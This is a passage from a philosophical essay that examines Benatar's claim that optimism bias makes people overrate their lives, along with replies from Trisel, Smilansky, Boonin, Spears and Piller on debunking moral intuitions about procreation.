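Most people say their lives are going well. Chappell relies on this when he argues that if we are glad our parents took a chance on us, we can expect our own children to feel the same. A reader's comment on his essay raises the possibility that many people are mistaken about whether their lives are worth living.

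Benatar thinks this kind of mistake is almost universal and names three causes. People have an optimism bias, so they remember good experiences better than bad ones and expect too much of the future. They adapt, so their ratings of their lives recover after a misfortune even if nothing has improved. They also compare themselves with others, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares.

Trisel objects that much of the evidence for the optimism bias comes from studies of college students. One review of studies in a leading psychology journal found that 67% of the American samples, and 80% of those from other countries, contained only undergraduate psychology students. A study comparing Canadian and Japanese students suggested that the bias may be limited to the West, and other studies found that many Japanese students expect bad events to happen to them more often than to other people.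 Trisel concludes that Benatar has shown only that many Western psychology students are too optimistic.

Benatar replies that the review was about psychology in general, and that researchers have also found the bias among people outside universities, including children and mill-workers. He says the Japanese results are about expectations for the future, so the same people may still remember the past too kindly or rate the present too highly. Even people with no optimism bias may adapt and make comparisons. Benatar is more convincing on the breadth of the evidence, although the Japanese findings do show that at least one kind of optimism isn't universal.

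Benatar's case is weaker on adaptation and comparison. Trisel points out that Benatar accepted in his 2006 book that both can lead people to understate the quality of their lives as well as overstate it. Benatar answers that both processes start from an optimistic baseline, so at worst they only partly cancel the optimism. Adaptation can also improve a person's life. If a man who loses a leg learns to sail and makes new friends, he may rate his life more highly because it has got better.

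*My Argument Against Benatar* objects that a bias can make people happier as well as mistaken. A woman who mostly remembers the good parts of her holidays enjoys remembering them, and this enjoyment is part of her life. The essay also notes that gloomy people tend to exaggerate the bad things in their lives. Benatar accepts that optimism improves people's lives somewhat, but denies that it makes them as good as people think.

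#### How large would the mistake have to be?

Saul Smilansky argues that life is usually good and that sincere reports of happiness are strong evidence. People tend to report more happiness in countries where conditions are better, as we would expect if their reports were accurate. Benatar replies that everybody could be overestimating how good their lives are, from different starting points. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too low would still rank a family correctly by weight. Smilansky's evidence is therefore compatible with a universal mistake, but Benatar's reply doesn't show how large the mistake is. Suppose Mira says that her life contains 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. If she is right about the happiness, she would have to be overlooking more than two-thirds of her suffering for it to exceed her happiness.

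Smilansky also asks why so few people end their lives if life is so bad. Benatar replies that evolution gives people a strong will to live, so their desire to keep living is a poor measure of how good their lives are. He adds that someone may still have good reason to continue a life that was not worth starting, which is enough to answer Smilansky without the point about evolution.

Part of the disagreement is about what standard to judge lives by. Benatar measures human lives against the best life that is logically possible, in which people are never ill and know far more than we do. Trisel calls this standard arbitrary and thinks we should judge lives by what the laws of nature allow. Benatar compares his standard to marking a student's work out of 100 without expecting anyone to get full marks. The comparison shows that his standard is coherent, but not that people who use a lower one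 are biased. A student can be pleased with a mark of 70 without mistaking it for 100. Similarly, a woman who says her life is good may know that she gets ill and will die before the age of 100, and mean that her life is good for a human being.

Benatar also uses the optimism bias to explain why Trisel disagrees with him. Trisel mentions that 94% of children are born without a serious birth defect and that 78% of patients in one study had no persistent pain in the previous year. Benatar calls Trisel's paper "an exemplary manifestation of an optimism bias". He also has a good reply to the figures. Birth defects are only one of many misfortunes, and the chance of persistent pain is much higher over a lifetime than over a year. But accusing Trisel of bias adds nothing to this reply, because his temperament doesn't affect whether his figures are sound, and he could just as easily call Benatar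 a pessimist.

The largest limitation is that the optimism bias concerns real lives. Boonin stipulates how much pleasure and pain the Lucky Child would have, so readers don't have to estimate it, although they may fill in the details from their own experience. If Benatar is right about the bias, people are wrong to think that their children will be like Mira, but they could still be right about what would be good or bad if a child were like Mira. He therefore needs the evidence about optimism for his claim that existence is a serious harm, but it does little to protect the basic asymmetry from counterexamples.

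### What is left if both sides are discounted?

A judgment is harder to debunk if the known biases work against it. Boonin expects most people to say that the Lucky Child would be lucky to exist. If they do, they say so despite two biases that should make them doubt it. Loss aversion makes the child's pain seem more important, and a poor grasp of large numbers makes the million units of pleasure seem smaller than they are. An evolved fondness for having children could still explain the judgment, but researchers could test this by asking about a happy creature on a distant planet that nobody will raise and that is nobody's descendant.

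Some of Benatar's evidence survives in the same way. If evolution inclines people to approve of having children, we might expect them to believe in a duty to have happy ones, and few people do. The burden on parents could also explain this, and that explanation is hard to rule out. The judgment about reasons, that it is strange to have a child for the child's own sake, is harder to explain away, because neither the burdens of parenthood nor loss aversion accounts for it. But Spears found that few people supported the procreation asymmetry and that they counted the prospect of a good life as relevant, so this judgment may not be common.

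The judgments about regret and distant places are the least trustworthy, because our difficulty in picturing absent people explains them well. People's ratings of their own lives are also somewhat unreliable, but much less so than Benatar needs to show that most lives are bad. The judgment that there is strong reason not to create somebody whose life would be nothing but agony remains almost fully trustworthy. Loss aversion may make that reason feel stronger, but even if happiness and suffering count equally, such a life has no happiness to weigh against the suffering.

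### Are general principles safer than cases?

If reactions to particular cases are so easily distorted, it may seem better to start from general principles, which stir up less feeling. Spears describes one difficulty in population ethics as a conflict between moral intuitions and formal results about what a complete and transitive ranking requires, and he thinks the intuitions may have to give way. Transitivity might deserve more confidence than those intuitions, since it holds across many comparisons unrelated to having children.

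Other principles are less secure. "First, do no harm" sounds wise, and Chappell sees the same thought behind anti-natalism. He answers with Tennyson's equally wise-sounding line that a love which ends in loss is better than no love. People can accept both sayings because they have different situations in mind, such as a surgeon unsure whether to operate and a widow remembering her marriage. When a principle is stated abstractly, it can be easy to overlook the situations where it fails, and loss aversion may affect judgments about principles as much as judgments about cases.

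Benatar suspects that people abandon the basic asymmetry only because they dislike its implications, but working out what a principle implies is the usual way to test it. A library might let readers keep a book until somebody else asks for it, then change the rule on finding that half its rare books have been gone for thirty years. Nobody would accuse the librarians of bias, because they hadn't noticed what the rule allowed when they adopted it.

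The basic asymmetry is also in a worse position than transitivity, because nearly all its support comes from judgments about cases. If those judgments are unreliable, so is that support. Finding the principle obvious in itself is one more judgment by the same mind, and psychologists could examine it too.

### Piller on attitudes that come before argument

Piller asks how much weight to give the moral attitudes people hold before they do any philosophy. One such attitude, which he finds in himself and in Aristotle, is that life in all its forms is marvellous. He says that an admirer of the white rhino is sad that the species is dying out, whereas an anti-natalist who cares about rhinos should be glad.

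On what Piller calls the external view, an attitude like this limits what philosophers may conclude. Elizabeth Anscombe took this view about executing the innocent, saying that anyone who thought it an open question "shows a corrupt mind". Sami Pihlström says something similar about Benatar. Piller disagrees because the same rule would forbid much of philosophy, including arguments that we can't know whether the external world exists.

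On the internal view, attitudes are part of the material that philosophers work with and, like the rest of it, need arguments to support them. Benatar holds this view when he dismisses the intuitions against him as unreflective and biased. A debunking argument can then seriously undermine an attitude, since the attitude has no support apart from arguments.

Piller defends a view between the two. Pre-philosophical attitudes cannot refute an argument, but they can be good grounds for refusing to act on it. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible, and hardly anybody can say at once what is wrong with his arguments. If an admirer of Zeno stayed away from meetings because he believed he couldn't get there, his colleagues would be right to laugh at him without first solving the paradox. David Hume concluded that nobody has good grounds for believing anything, then went off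 to dine and play backgammon. Piller thinks we may treat Benatar's argument in the same way, as a puzzle about the value of life rather than a plan for ending it. A person who adopts such a radical conclusion may lack common sensibilities or trust too much in his own cleverness.

The comparison with Zeno makes the critics of anti-natalism look more justified than they are, because we can see people move but can't see that a life is good for somebody by comparison with her never having existed. People have also relied on firm attitudes to defend terrible practices. A slave-owner in 1800 could have admitted that he had no answer to the abolitionists and still refused to free anyone, because slavery had always seemed natural to him. Piller accepts that what he considers humility may look like obstinacy to others, and he says that his moral objection has force only for people who share his attitude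 to life.

His objection is also narrower than it may sound. He objects to discussing how to end all life, but is happy to discuss whether existence is a harm. A couple who read Benatar and decide not to have children are acting on his argument, but most people's attitudes already permit that choice. If the couple already want children and can't find the mistake in Benatar's argument, Piller's view allows them to have children while they look for it.
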